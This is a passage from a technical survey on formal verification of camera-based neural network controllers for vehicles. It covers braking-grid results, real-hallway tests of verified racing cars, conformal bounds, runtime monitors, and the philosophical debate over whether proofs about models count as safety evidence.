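|---|---|---|
| A proof that every start in the cell is safe | Verified | Certified |
| A proof that every start in the cell fails | Falsified | Certified |
| A failing run from some start, but no proof about all of them | Falsified | Unknown |
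| Neither a proof nor a failing run | Unresolved | Unknown |

A falsified cell may therefore contain many safe states. Akinwande and colleagues mark the whole cell unsafe so that the verified region contains only safe states. An undecided cell may be entirely safe but unproven because of padding, or it may contain a state that leads to a collision the simulations missed. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 random simulations per cell. If none ends in a collision, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.06% of random runs from that cell would.

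Geng and colleagues separate undecided cells into two kinds. A mixed cell contains both good and bad starts, so no method can certify it whole, and the program has to split it along the boundary between them. In a loose cell, all starts have the same outcome, but the computed set is too wide to show it, so the program splits the cell in the direction that most changes the controller's commands.

They also explain why large sets of starting states are so difficult with a camera. A wide range of states produces a wide range of images, which makes the bounds on the controller's commands loose. On boxes 1% as wide as the initial set, the camera surrogate and controller cause 36 to 62% of the excess width of the reachable set, depending on the problem. On boxes 10% as wide, they cause 83 to 96%. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, but the number of boxes multiplies, especially with four state variables.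 These are the results for their four problems, with 400 seconds of computing for the two-variable problems and 800 for the others:

| Problem | Starting states | Time covered | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car, four variables | 6–8 m, 6–6.4 m/s, a range of brake strengths | 2 s | 44.45% |
| Pole on a cart, four variables | 3.4–6.9° from upright | 0.4 s | 91.82% |
| Pendulum, two variables | 57–115° from upright, turning at 4.5–5 rad/s | 1 s | 95.69% |
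| Car on a hill, two variables | 29% of all modeled states | 20 steps | 98.99% |

The last column gives the share of the initial set for which the requirement was proved either met or violated. For example, the car on the hill has to reach the top within 20 steps, which is impossible from a standstill at the far end of its initial set, and a proof of that failure counts as certified. For the braking car, about 80% of randomly sampled starts meet the requirement, so proofs of failure can account for at most about 20 of the 44 percentage points certified. The share of the initial set proved to meet the requirement is therefore between about 24% and 44%.

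### Deciding every cell of the braking grid

The braking results of Cai et al. and Akinwande et al. cover a much larger region, though with only two state variables. All three rows below are for 20 images a second.

| Result | Safe | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, gray images | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, gray images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, color images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

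The cells that had been open took nearly all of the 1,043 GPU-hours behind the complete gray result, at about 16 minutes each, while those already known to be safe took about 13 seconds each. Akinwande and colleagues say the earlier result took 374 GPU-hours, but Cai and colleagues report that figure for their 10 Hz controller, so it is not directly comparable with the 1,043 GPU-hours.

When Akinwande and colleagues reported the color result, after 550 GPU-hours, the program had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They expect the whole grid to take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the remaining cells are as hard as the last gray ones were.

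The 3,464 falsified cells are weak evidence against the controller, because most contain states from which no controller could avoid a collision. A system's controlled invariant set, which *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) studies for other systems, contains the states from which some choice of commands, not necessarily this controller's, keeps the system within its limits forever. For the braking car, the best choice is full braking from the first step. With the published constants, about 3,310 cells contain at least one state from which even full braking ends in a collision. Only about 150 falsified cells, or 1.5% of the grid, are therefore due to the controller and the images it receives.

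The horizon isn't a real limitation here either, because every modeled run ends within it, in a stop or a collision. The horizon is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, which is how long the modeled car takes to roll to a stop from 30 m/s with its brakes off.

### Full coverage of a simplified model

For the gray braking car, the small initial set and the short horizon are thus no longer shortcuts within the model. Anyone can look up a distance and speed in the grid to see whether the modeled car is safe from there. However, the grid stops at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and a car on a motorway may go faster.

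Deciding more cells would not remove the other simplifications. The images still come from a generator with its latent variables held within 0.01 of zero, the controller still receives the exact speed, and the brakes still respond at once. The horizon is long enough only because of another simplification, that the modeled car slows at 2.53 m/s² without braking. At the 0.42 m/s² that Geng and colleagues use as their nominal value, a car would coast for 71 seconds, and the proof would need a horizon six times as long. Adding a third state variable would also make coverage a problem again, since the computation required could rise a hundredfold.

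An experiment with a physical car shows how much the remaining simplifications can matter. *Case Study* (2019) describes the verification of controllers that steer a small racing car around a corner using laser measurements. The verification covered a set of starting states 20 cm wide and a run of 7 seconds. The program divided the set into slices of 0.5 cm or less and checked each separately, and one controller passed with slices of 0.2 cm. In a real hallway with the same dimensions, that controller completed nine of ten runs when the researchers had covered most of the reflective surfaces. With the surfaces uncovered, it crashed in all ten because reflected laser beams made walls disappear from its measurements, an effect the model did not include.

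## Measuring and monitoring the gap between model and vehicle

The racing car crashed in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the proof, but the laser measurements were wrong. The team ran each of a dozen controllers on the car repeatedly and published every outcome, so the experiment gives a rough measure of how far a vehicle's behavior can differ from a model that seems to fit it.

### Ten verified controllers in a real hallway

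*Case Study* uses a one-tenth-scale car that runs at constant throttle and reaches about 2.4 m/s. A neural network sends it a steering command ten times a second. The network receives 21 of the 1,081 distances in a full laser scan, because the verification tool could handle only about 40. Unlike a camera image, a laser scan can be calculated with a formula from the positions of the car and the walls, so the team needed no trained surrogate. They tried to prove that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall during a seven-second run around a right-angled corner.

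The proof succeeded for ten of the twelve controllers. The team then drove each of the twelve ten times in the unmodified hallway and ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered. Adding up their results gives:

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces mostly covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with a proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

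The theorem allows no crashes. The true number of violations may also be higher than the table shows, because the team counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, even if it came within 30 cm of one.

Nearly all runs in the covered hallway were safe, but the two controllers without a proof did as well as the ten with one. These counts support a weaker claim than the team's conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behavior where the surroundings match the model, and twenty runs are too few to say more.

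The crashes came from the reflected laser beams described earlier, and some of these faults remained even after the team had covered most of the surfaces. Rays that did return to the scanner were fairly accurate, with more than 90% within 5 cm of the formula. The proof assumes that they are exact, though. If one ray in ten were off by more than 5 cm, independently of the others, 89% of the 21-ray scans would contain at least one such ray. (The errors are probably not independent. The team suspects that the larger ones came from mismeasuring the car's orientation, which affects every ray at once.)

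Once the team knew about the fault, they could imitate it. They took four of the verified controllers and simulated them with five rays missing at random near the corner:

| Controller | Slice width needed for the proof | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 cm | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| B | 0.2 cm | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| C | 0.5 cm | 75% | 9 of 10 |
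| D | 0.5 cm | 83% | 9 of 10 |

All four controllers have the same proof of safety, but their results in the hallway differ greatly. The second column hints at this difference. A controller that needs thinner slices reacts more sharply to its inputs, which makes it harder to verify. Of the ten verified controllers, the seven that passed with 0.5 cm slices were safe in 52 of 70 runs in the unmodified hallway, and the three that needed 0.2 cm slices were safe in 12 of 30. This evidence is suggestive at best, because six of the seven also came from a newer training algorithm. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) apply a related idea during training. They enlarge the controller's region of verified operation, and report that the size of this region indicates the controller's quality before deployment.

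The crash rates do not carry over to cameras, and neither does the particular fault, since a camera doesn't fail to detect a wall just because it is shiny. Cameras do share the broader problem that a hallway can match the model in every measured dimension and still differ in how its surfaces reflect light. Glass doors and wet floors cause camera errors too. The gap is also harder to measure for cameras, because there is no formula for checking an image in centimeters.

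The camera-based proofs for the taxiing aircraft and the braking car have so far been checked only against simulators. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in learned world models also occur in the real world. That is a good reason to search a surrogate model for failures, but a proof requires the converse, that the vehicle will not fail if the surrogate does not.

### Widening a proved tube with recorded runs

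Recorded runs can also become part of the guarantee. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a list of past errors into a limit on the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use for designing controllers, verifying them before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. Applied to a proved tube, meaning the reachable sets from the first step to the last, it works as follows:

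1. Drive the vehicle n times from random starting states in the initial set.
2. Run the model from the same starting states, and for each pair of runs write down the largest distance between vehicle and model at any step. This gives n numbers.
3. Sort them from smallest to largest and take the one ranked ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the chance of failure that the engineer accepts and the brackets mean rounding up.
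4. Widen every reachable set by that distance in all directions, and check the wider sets against the unsafe states.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest gap is 0.4 m, and a proof keeps the modeled aircraft within 9.5 m of the centerline. Adding the gap widens the tube to 9.9 m, which is still on the runway, so a new run stays on the runway with probability at least 95%. If the original tube had reached 9.7 m, the widened tube would have reached 10.1 m, which is off the runway, and the repaired proof would have failed.

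If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest old gap. This holds however the gaps are distributed and whatever causes them. A gap measured on a real vehicle includes the effects of tire slip, sensor noise and brake lag as well as the camera's errors, so one number covers most of the idealizations in the earlier sections. That number also covers a whole run, so there is no need to add up a worst-case error at every step.

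The widened theorem is weaker than the original because it holds for a random starting state rather than for every one. A 95% guarantee can therefore be correct even if 4% of the starting states always produce a huge gap.

Bounding a small risk also takes many runs, because the rank can be at most n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. That is 19 runs for α = 0.05, but 999,999 runs for a failure chance of one in a million. The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded. About 2.5% of those sets would produce a widened tube that contains fewer than 90% of new runs.

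The 95% guarantee depends on exchangeability, the condition that reordering the runs, old and new together, would not change their joint probability. New weather or a new site breaks this condition. Suppose the engineer recorded all 99 runs on dry days, one later trip in ten is in rain, and every rainy trip leaves the tube. The guarantee then falls to 0.9 × 95% ≈ 86%, and to zero for someone who drives only in the rain. Changing the controller also breaks exchangeability, because the new controller takes the vehicle through other states and responds differently to the same images. Li and colleagues call this the "no distribution shift" assumption in their survey, and note that without it the confidence from conformal monitoring can no longer be trusted.

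### Two attempts with images

In the first version of their work on surrogates without latent variables, from December 2025, Geng and colleagues ran the original loop and the surrogate loop from the same starting states, computed a conformal bound on the distance between them, and used this bound to widen the reachable set. The figures in the earlier table comparing surrogates, such as 0.093 for the pole on a cart, are these bounds.

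That is a lot for a pole. If the whole deviation fell on the pole's angle, 0.093 radians would be 5.3°, nearly half of the 12° that the pole may lean. The widening accordingly cost most of the proofs for this problem, with recall falling from 0.85 to 0.13. (The paper is inconsistent about which outcome counts as positive, but wider sets can only lower the share of good starts that the program recognizes as good.)

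In practice the team widened only the set for the last step, which supports a claim about where a run ends but not about what happens on the way. The "real" runs were also simulations in Gym, so the bound measures the gap between two programs. The November 2026 revision drops the conformal step and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, places the bound at a different point in the loop, on the error of the position estimate. A reachability program then carries that error through the controller and the dynamics, so the proof needs no image generator, much as with a perception contract.

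Their image-based test is the car on a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a 400 × 600 pixel picture, and the team blurred the pictures, which they had not done in training. The network's errors depended strongly on the car's position, so a single error limit for the whole hill would be too loose almost everywhere. The method instead divides the hill into regions and computes a limit for each, using a search program to choose borders that keep the limits tight.

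The team simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps. They used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the limits, and 2,000 to test them. With a target of 95% and seven regions, 95.2% of the test runs stayed within the limits at every step. The reachable sets were 21% smaller than those from the best limits that depended on time instead of position, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48.

Treating each run as a whole reduces the number of runs needed. An engineer who treated each of the 90 steps separately would have to divide the 5% allowance by 90 and, by the formula above, would need at least 1,799 runs to get a finite limit.

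The paper describes the blur as a distribution shift, which is true for the network but not for the guarantee, because the runs used to compute the limits had the same blur as the test runs. The 95% guarantee would no longer apply under a different blur. The method also assumes that the dynamics model is correct. It covers errors in the position estimate, whereas the widened tube covers every kind of error that occurred in the recorded runs. An engineer with a physical vehicle and an imperfect model of its brakes would need a bound like the widened tube, either alone or combined with the first method.

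### A guarantee that weakens in a new environment

Peper and colleagues try to measure the change that conformal methods assume is absent, and to attach that measurement to the guarantee. Their method has three steps.

The first step is abstraction. The program divides the range of states into tiles, and the team records many position estimates in each tile. The program then counts how often the estimate is off by each amount and turns each frequency into a confidence interval, such as 12 to 25% instead of 18%. Combining these intervals with the vehicle's dynamics gives a model that lists, for each tile, the tiles the vehicle can reach next and the range of probabilities for reaching each one.

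The second is verification, in which a standard tool for probabilistic models uses the most harmful probabilities the intervals allow to compute a lower bound, 1 − β, on the chance of a safe run.

The third step, validation, is the comparison described earlier, which gives the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates in the new environment fall inside the old intervals. With confidence 1 − γ, a run in the new environment is therefore safe with a probability of at least 1 − β. The new data lower the confidence in this bound but leave β unchanged. If the confidence falls to zero, the old analysis no longer applies, though the vehicle may still be safe.

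The first case study is the simulated waypoint agent described earlier. With 576 tiles and 200 estimates in each, the lower limit on success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from the closest of the reported starting points. These limits are very cautious. Every run succeeded in the four repetitions of the unchanged environment, while the verified limit used for comparison was 58%. Multiplying that 58% by the 65 to 78% confidence from the validation step gives an overall assurance of about 38 to 45%.

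The limit also depends heavily on tile width. In a separate comparison, it was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide and 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide. The paper doesn't explain why half-unit tiles gave only 69% in the main result.

The second case study is another version of the car on a hill, using images with random noise added to every pixel. In one example, the noise shifted the network's position estimate by 0.25, about a seventh of the 1.8-long track. The paper reports a 99.91% chance of reaching the top within 200 steps from each of two starting states, both with the car already high on the slope and moving fast. With Gym's standard constants, the car would reach the top from either state within four steps even if the controller pushed backward the whole time, so these two results provide no evidence about the network. The paper reports no test of this car in a changed environment.

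Peper and colleagues acknowledge that their models grow quickly and that comparing environments tile by tile takes a lot of data. They plan to apply the method to racing drones and to camera-based landing.

### Monitors that run while the vehicle drives

Validation takes hundreds of runs, so it is too slow to respond when a car drives into a rain shower. To catch such changes, engineers use a monitor, a program that checks during the drive whether the proof's assumptions still hold.

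Many existing monitors, like the one that Cai and Koutsoukos tested on the braking car, look for unusual images. But an unusual image may be harmless, and Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, point out that such an alarm often has no clear connection to the safety proof. They start from the proof instead:

1. Verify the system and write down the assumptions that are sufficient for safety, joined by "and" and "or".
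2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, given the measurements so far.
3. Combine these probabilities, following the "and"s and "or"s, into one estimate that the proof applies at this moment.

The team tested five ways of combining the probabilities in two case studies, the car on a hill and an underwater vehicle. The combined monitors predicted safety violations better than the individual ones.

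A monitor can use only what the vehicle measures. It can detect weak brakes by comparing the measured speed after each brake command with the model's prediction, but only once the car has braked, and before an emergency stop there may be nothing to compare. Some errors never show up. If the network reads every distance 5 m too long, the estimates still shrink by the right amount from one image to the next, so comparing their changes with the car's speed doesn't reveal the error. In the racing car's hallway, a monitor could flag a ray that shows open space between two rays that show a wall, but it would also flag every open door.

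A monitor that checks 20 images a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand raises 72 false alarms an hour. Waiting for ten suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm removes most of these if the errors are independent, but it takes half a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m.

Overconfidence in a monitor is more serious than underconfidence, which only causes too many alarms, so Ruchkin and colleagues define a separate measure that counts only overconfidence. On this measure, the error is 15 percentage points if a monitor reports 95% confidence in an assumption that holds 80% of the time, and zero if the two figures are swapped.

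A monitor that checks overly strict assumptions will raise alarms constantly. Ruchkin and colleagues observe that a monitor for a proof that assumes zero measurement noise would reject the model on almost any real system. Most of the camera-based proofs described so far would have this problem. A monitor can usefully flag abnormal noise only if the proof tolerates ordinary noise.

### An alarm needs somewhere to go

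Ruchkin and colleagues list three responses to an alarm, each of which takes time and space: switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery maneuver, or asking a human for help.

The taxiing aircraft can easily fall back on stopping. At 5 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s² (a value chosen for illustration), it rolls 6.25 m. If it points 10° outward, it moves 1.1 m sideways while stopping, so the alarm has to come before it is 8.9 m off center. The braking car has less room. Full braking from 20 m/s takes 25.2 m in the model, so an alarm 20 m from the obstacle comes too late to prevent a collision. If the monitor waits for ten suspicious images before raising the alarm, the first has to appear at least 35 m away.

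The fallback also relies on assumptions. Full braking needs no image, so it is a good response when the camera may be unreliable, but it is a poor response to weak brakes because it depends on them. A proof that the fallback is safe must cover every state in which an alarm can occur, without using the assumption that the alarm put in doubt.

### When two harmless errors meet

Suppose a car at 20 m/s begins full braking when it estimates that a stationary car is 32 m away. Its brakes deliver 8 m/s², so it stops in 25 m with 7 m to spare. The engineer tests two assumptions, one at a time:

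| What is wrong | True distance when braking starts | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 m | 25 m | Stops 7 m short |
| Distance reads 5 m too long | 27 m | 25 m | Stops 2 m short |
| Brakes deliver only 6.5 m/s² | 32 m | 30.8 m | Stops 1.2 m short |
| Both | 27 m | 30.8 m | Hits the car at 7 m/s |

The car passes each test separately but collides when the distance error and weaker braking occur together. Separate monitors would not help either. If one allows distance errors of up to 5 m and the other allows braking deceleration as low as 6.5 m/s², neither raises an alarm before the collision.

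Smaller effects combine in the same way. For the car in the table, a 0.2 s delay adds 4.0 m to the stopping distance, a 5% downhill slope adds 1.6 m, and a tailwind adds about 0.2 m. A 5 m safety margin covers any one of these effects but not all three together.

Two rare errors are more likely to coincide if they share a cause. Rain, for example, covers the road with reflections that confuse the distance estimate, and it also makes the road slippery. Suppose each error occurs on 1% of trips. If the errors are independent, they coincide on one trip in 10,000. If rain is the only cause of either error and always produces both, they coincide on one trip in 100.

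Dependence between assumptions affects how a monitor should combine their probabilities. Ruchkin and colleagues treat the assumptions as conditionally independent, and mention statistical tools that could relax this. For assumptions joined by "and", multiplying is fairly harmless. If safety needs ten assumptions that each hold with 99% probability, the product is 90.4%, and the true value lies between 90% and 99% however the failures are related. For assumptions joined by "or", multiplying the failure probabilities can be badly wrong. The car in the table is safe if the distance estimate is good or the brakes are good. Multiplying gives a 0.01% chance that both fail, but the true figure could be 1%.

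The method of Peper and colleagues has a joint-failure problem as well. Their theorem requires the new error rates to fall inside the old intervals in all tiles at once, but the confidence they report is the median over single tiles. They update their beliefs about each tile independently, so the joint probability is the product of the single-tile probabilities. If a run passes through 20 tiles and each conforms with 70% probability, the probability that all of them conform is 0.08%. The first step has a smaller version of the same problem because, as published, it divides the 5% error allowance among the error sizes within a tile but not among the tiles. Up to 50 of the hill car's 1,008 tiles could therefore be expected to have an interval that misses the true rate.

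The remedy is to prove safety over combinations of values. Ruchkin and colleagues describe dividing the joint space of starting states and model parameters into small boxes, verifying each box, and using the union of the boxes that pass as the assumption. For the car in the table, that union would exclude combinations where both errors are large, and a monitor could check the pair of values against it. However, the work grows quickly with the number of parameters. Testing ten values of each of six parameters takes 60 trials if the parameters are varied one at a time, but a million if every combination is tested. With only two unknown brake constants, Geng and colleagues had to leave more than half of their braking car's starting states undecided.

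## Whether a proof about a simplified model counts as safety evidence

An engineer who has a proof, some recorded runs and a set of monitors still needs an argument that leads from the model to the vehicle. Written out, it is:

1. No run of the model enters the unsafe set.
2. Every run that the vehicle can produce under the stated conditions is also a run of the model.
3. The vehicle stays within the stated conditions.
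4. Therefore the vehicle never enters the unsafe set.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the vehicle may still crash has to doubt one of the three premises.

Mathematics can prove premise 1, barring rounding errors and bugs in the verification tool. Premise 2 compares equations with a physical machine, so it needs measurement. One recorded run that doesn't fit the model is enough to refute it, but measurements can't prove it, however many runs they cover. Mathematics can reduce what has to be measured, for example by showing that premise 2 holds whenever the brakes deliver between 4 and 9 m/s². Premise 3 concerns each day's operation, so somebody has to recheck it every day.

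When something goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether premise 2 or premise 3 failed. A car that stops too late may be on ice, outside the stated conditions, or on a dry road with brakes weaker than the model allows. Keeping the car off ice would address the first problem, but the second requires a new proof with a corrected brake model. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, call for methods that distinguish a system outside its operating envelope from one whose model misrepresents that envelope.

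Doubts about the premises add up. Suppose the engineer is 99.9% sure of premise 1, 90% sure of premise 2 and 95% sure of premise 3. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 15.1%, so the engineer can be at least 84.9% confident in the conclusion. A verification tool that cuts the doubt about premise 1 to one in a million would raise that minimum to 85.0%. Halving the doubt about premise 2 would instead raise it to 89.9%.

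These figures are invented, and they make the published camera proofs look better than they are. Most of those proofs assume that brakes or steering respond instantly, so premise 2 is false. The vehicle may still be safe, but the argument no longer shows that it is, so the proof counts as evidence only in a weaker sense, if at all.

### Smith: the moon over Greenland

Computer scientists had this dispute about ordinary programs in the 1980s. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith argues that proving the program correct would probably not have exposed the problem, because the model behind both the program and its specification left out the moon.

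Computers act on the world through a model. A model has to leave most things out to be usable, but an action affects the real world, including whatever the model omits. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both in the model's terms, so the proof shows only that two descriptions agree. Smith wanted to rename it a proof of "relative consistency", and held that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world.

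The specification can also fail to capture what people want. Smith imagines a program that must split a number into two factors. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The braking requirement of Geng and colleagues has a similar gap, since a car can satisfy it while still rolling toward an obstacle 9 cm away. So the argument above depends on the unstated premise that the unsafe set contains everything people would call unsafe.

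A closed-loop proof addresses part of this criticism by including a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which the program proofs of 1985 mostly left out. But the criticism then applies to that larger model. It also applies to simulation, which in Smith's view tests a program only against a model. When researchers check a camera surrogate against X-Plane or CARLA, they are comparing two models.

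Smith's claim that no theory connects model and world is less true now, since conformance testing and conformal prediction are partial theories of that connection. Smith was also writing about missile defense, which nobody could test in its real setting, whereas a taxiing controller can be tested on an empty runway with a pilot ready to brake. Smith does allow proofs some value, as "at best added insurance" on top of experience in real use.

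### Fetzer and the replies

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause events in a physical machine. He wrote that a generally applicable and completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Ten computer scientists replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and its target a straw man, because verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees. Fetzer answered that some prominent researchers had promised them. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, and said the article's point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it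 can guarantee how a program will perform.

Apart from the insults, the two positions are close. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten, later wrote in a column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The blogger egdaylight places that column alongside Smith's paper.

A quicker reply to Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible is that verification compares a program with a specification, and an engineer can choose a specification that is always true. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that the proof then takes one step. This refutes the literal claim, but Fetzer was concerned with informative theorems, and a specification such as "the car will either hit the obstacle or not" is uninformative because it is true of every car.

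Other replies are more useful for camera-based controllers. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) reports one by Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith). They concede that a physical AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart. But they argue that the gap is small enough to ignore, and that anyone who denies a useful link between the two would have to reject physics as well. In their view, verification aims at highly accurate predictions rather than certainty.

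Barwise largely agrees. Program verification is applied mathematics, and its theorems apply to the world to the extent that the model fits it. He calls mistaking a model for the thing modeled the "Fallacy of Identification." Models of computers fit unusually well because people built the machines and know how they work, but models of a computer's surroundings and users fit much worse. Many apparent program bugs come from situations that nobody anticipated.

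This defense works for the controller C, because a processor carries out the network's arithmetic almost exactly as written. It works fairly well for the dynamics model f on a dry road at moderate speed, where engineers can measure the error. It does not yet work for the camera P, because nobody has shown that the gap between generated images and real ones is small enough to ignore. Fetzer's pessimism, though excessive for computers, is therefore reasonable for a camera surrogate.

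In that debate, Barwise quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare as saying that all consequences of executing a program follow from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Camera proofs have the same ambiguity. In many of the computations, "for every environment in E" means every point in a small box of latent variables, although it sounds like a statement about weather.

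The newer discussion of formal proofs for AI systems has reached a similar position on hardware. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* grants that a verified microprocessor still runs in an imperfect physical world, but argues that partial verification would be worthwhile if it became cheap enough.

### What a proof adds to testing

Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof, still test the parts that the proof takes for granted, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what users expect. Paulson (2025) adds in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* that testing verified code tests the model.

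Paulson also explains why testing alone is not enough. An experienced driver can predict from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill or a dirt road. Testing a computer is more like testing a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A camera-based controller makes a real vehicle somewhat unpredictable in this way. Julian and colleagues showed that changes of about seven gray levels per pixel can steer a simulated aircraft off the taxiway.

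Cai and colleagues defend surrogate verification as a kind of analysis that goes beyond simulation and tests, though they do not claim that it proves the real car safe. The set of "all images with a car 5 m ahead" has no precise definition, but the set of all images that a given image generator can produce for 5 m does, so a program can check every image in it, including those that no test produced.

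The braking grid shows how much the proofs added. Cai and colleagues' random simulations found no collision from 6,537 cells, and Akinwande and colleagues later proved all but one of these safe. The simulations were therefore wrong about one cell. Nobody could have known this without the proofs, and a rare failure matters more in a car that thousands of people drive. Still, simulation had already revealed nearly everything about this model, and the remaining doubt was about the real car.

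Road testing has its own limits. Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours without an accident. A hundred cars driving around the clock would need 3.4 years, assuming endless daylight, and would have to start again whenever somebody retrained the network. Leahy and colleagues note that an unverified system would be on the road throughout the testing. A proof about an idealized model does not reduce the 3 million hours by any known amount.

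A proof about a simplified model can still be evidence in the weaker sense that it raises the probability that the controller is safe. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidate controllers are dangerous on the road. Of those 50, 25 have faults the model can represent, and 25 have faults it leaves out, such as a poor response to brake lag. If the verifier passes every controller that is safe in the model, 75 pass and 25 of those are dangerous, so the dangerous share falls from 50% to 33%. If all 50 had faults outside the model, all 100 would pass and the proof would not be evidence of safety.

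So the proof's value depends on whether the model includes the ways the vehicle fails. Tests of camera-based vehicles provide some evidence about this. Perception errors caused every failure in the tests of TaxiNet and in Miao and colleagues' tests in rain and fog. A proof that left out the camera would have missed all of these failures, and a proof limited to clear skies would have missed those in rain and fog. A camera surrogate is therefore an improvement, even though nobody can justify premise 2 for it.

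### Is a failure in the model more informative?

Some defenders retreat to a narrower claim, that a failure found in the model is informative even when a proof is not. The logic only partly supports this. For a proof to carry over, every run of the vehicle has to be a run of the model. For a failure to carry over, the failing run of the model has to be one that the vehicle can produce. The three kinds of simplification affect the two results differently, if the rest of the model is accurate:

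| Simplification | A proof | A failing run |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Holds in the stated conditions | Real, in the stated conditions |
| Conservative simplification | Holds for the vehicle | Possibly a false alarm |
| Idealization | Possibly false of the vehicle | Possibly a false alarm |

A conservative model thus strengthens proofs and weakens failures.

The Viper microprocessor shows that an error found in a formal model may not exist in the product. Britain's Ministry of Defence designed Viper for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants, and manufacturers sold it as a verified chip. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) describes Cohn's own proofs, which were still incomplete. The project found errors in two of the formal models, but none of them appeared in the manufactured chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different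 design documents. The errors therefore showed that the models being verified did not quite match the chips being sold.

Cohn's first formal description of one circuit diagram had two line names swapped, and Cohn derived plausible-looking results from it before noticing the error by chance.

For the braking car, many failures are more trustworthy than the proofs. All but about 150 of the cells with a collision contain states where the car is too close and too fast for even full braking to prevent a crash, whatever the images look like. If the real brakes are weaker or slower than the model's, the real car will crash from those states too. In the remaining cells, the collision depends on generated images that a real camera might never take.

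Unlike a proof, which covers all runs, a failing run gives engineers a specific case they can try to reproduce. They can drive a car at a foam dummy from the same distance and speed. One crash confirms the failure, but ten safe stops show, with 95% confidence, only that the car crashes less than 26% of the time under these conditions.

### Uses that don't depend on premise 2

Finding design faults is the clearest of these uses. Julian and Kochenderfer's delayed-pilot analysis showed that a collision-avoidance system could keep reversing its instructions, and an engineer could understand the flaw once the program had found it. Reid's *Finding Bugs versus Proving Absence of Bugs* describes a tool that checks processor designs over only a limited number of cycles, so it cannot prove that no bugs remain. The team still valued it, partly because managers can count the bugs it finds.

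The number of proved cells is a poor way to compare controllers, since it also depends on how easily the tool can bound the network. In the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, the most accurate network had the fewest proofs. Comparing failures in the same model is fairer, because some of the model's errors affect both controllers alike. But the errors don't cancel completely. On the verified racing cars, missing laser rays affected some controllers far more than others.

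Proofs also require people to write down their assumptions. Cohn points out that a formal theorem states them in its "if" clause, and that advertising and other informal summaries easily omit them. Engineers can turn each assumption into a test. The braking theorem, for example, assumes that the car slows at 2.53 m/s² with its brakes off, so a car coasting from 20 m/s should slow to 14.9 m/s after two seconds. At the 0.42 m/s² that Geng and colleagues use, it would still be moving at 19.2 m/s. One coasting run on a flat road would show which number is closer, but engineers would have little reason to try it without a theorem that depends on the number.

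### What regulators and standards ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the high-risk requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the first proposal to November 10, 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, that proposal prepares the industry for two levels of AI, assistance to people and human-AI teaming, and a second proposal in 2026 was to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A function that taxis an aircraft with no pilot seems to go beyond both levels.

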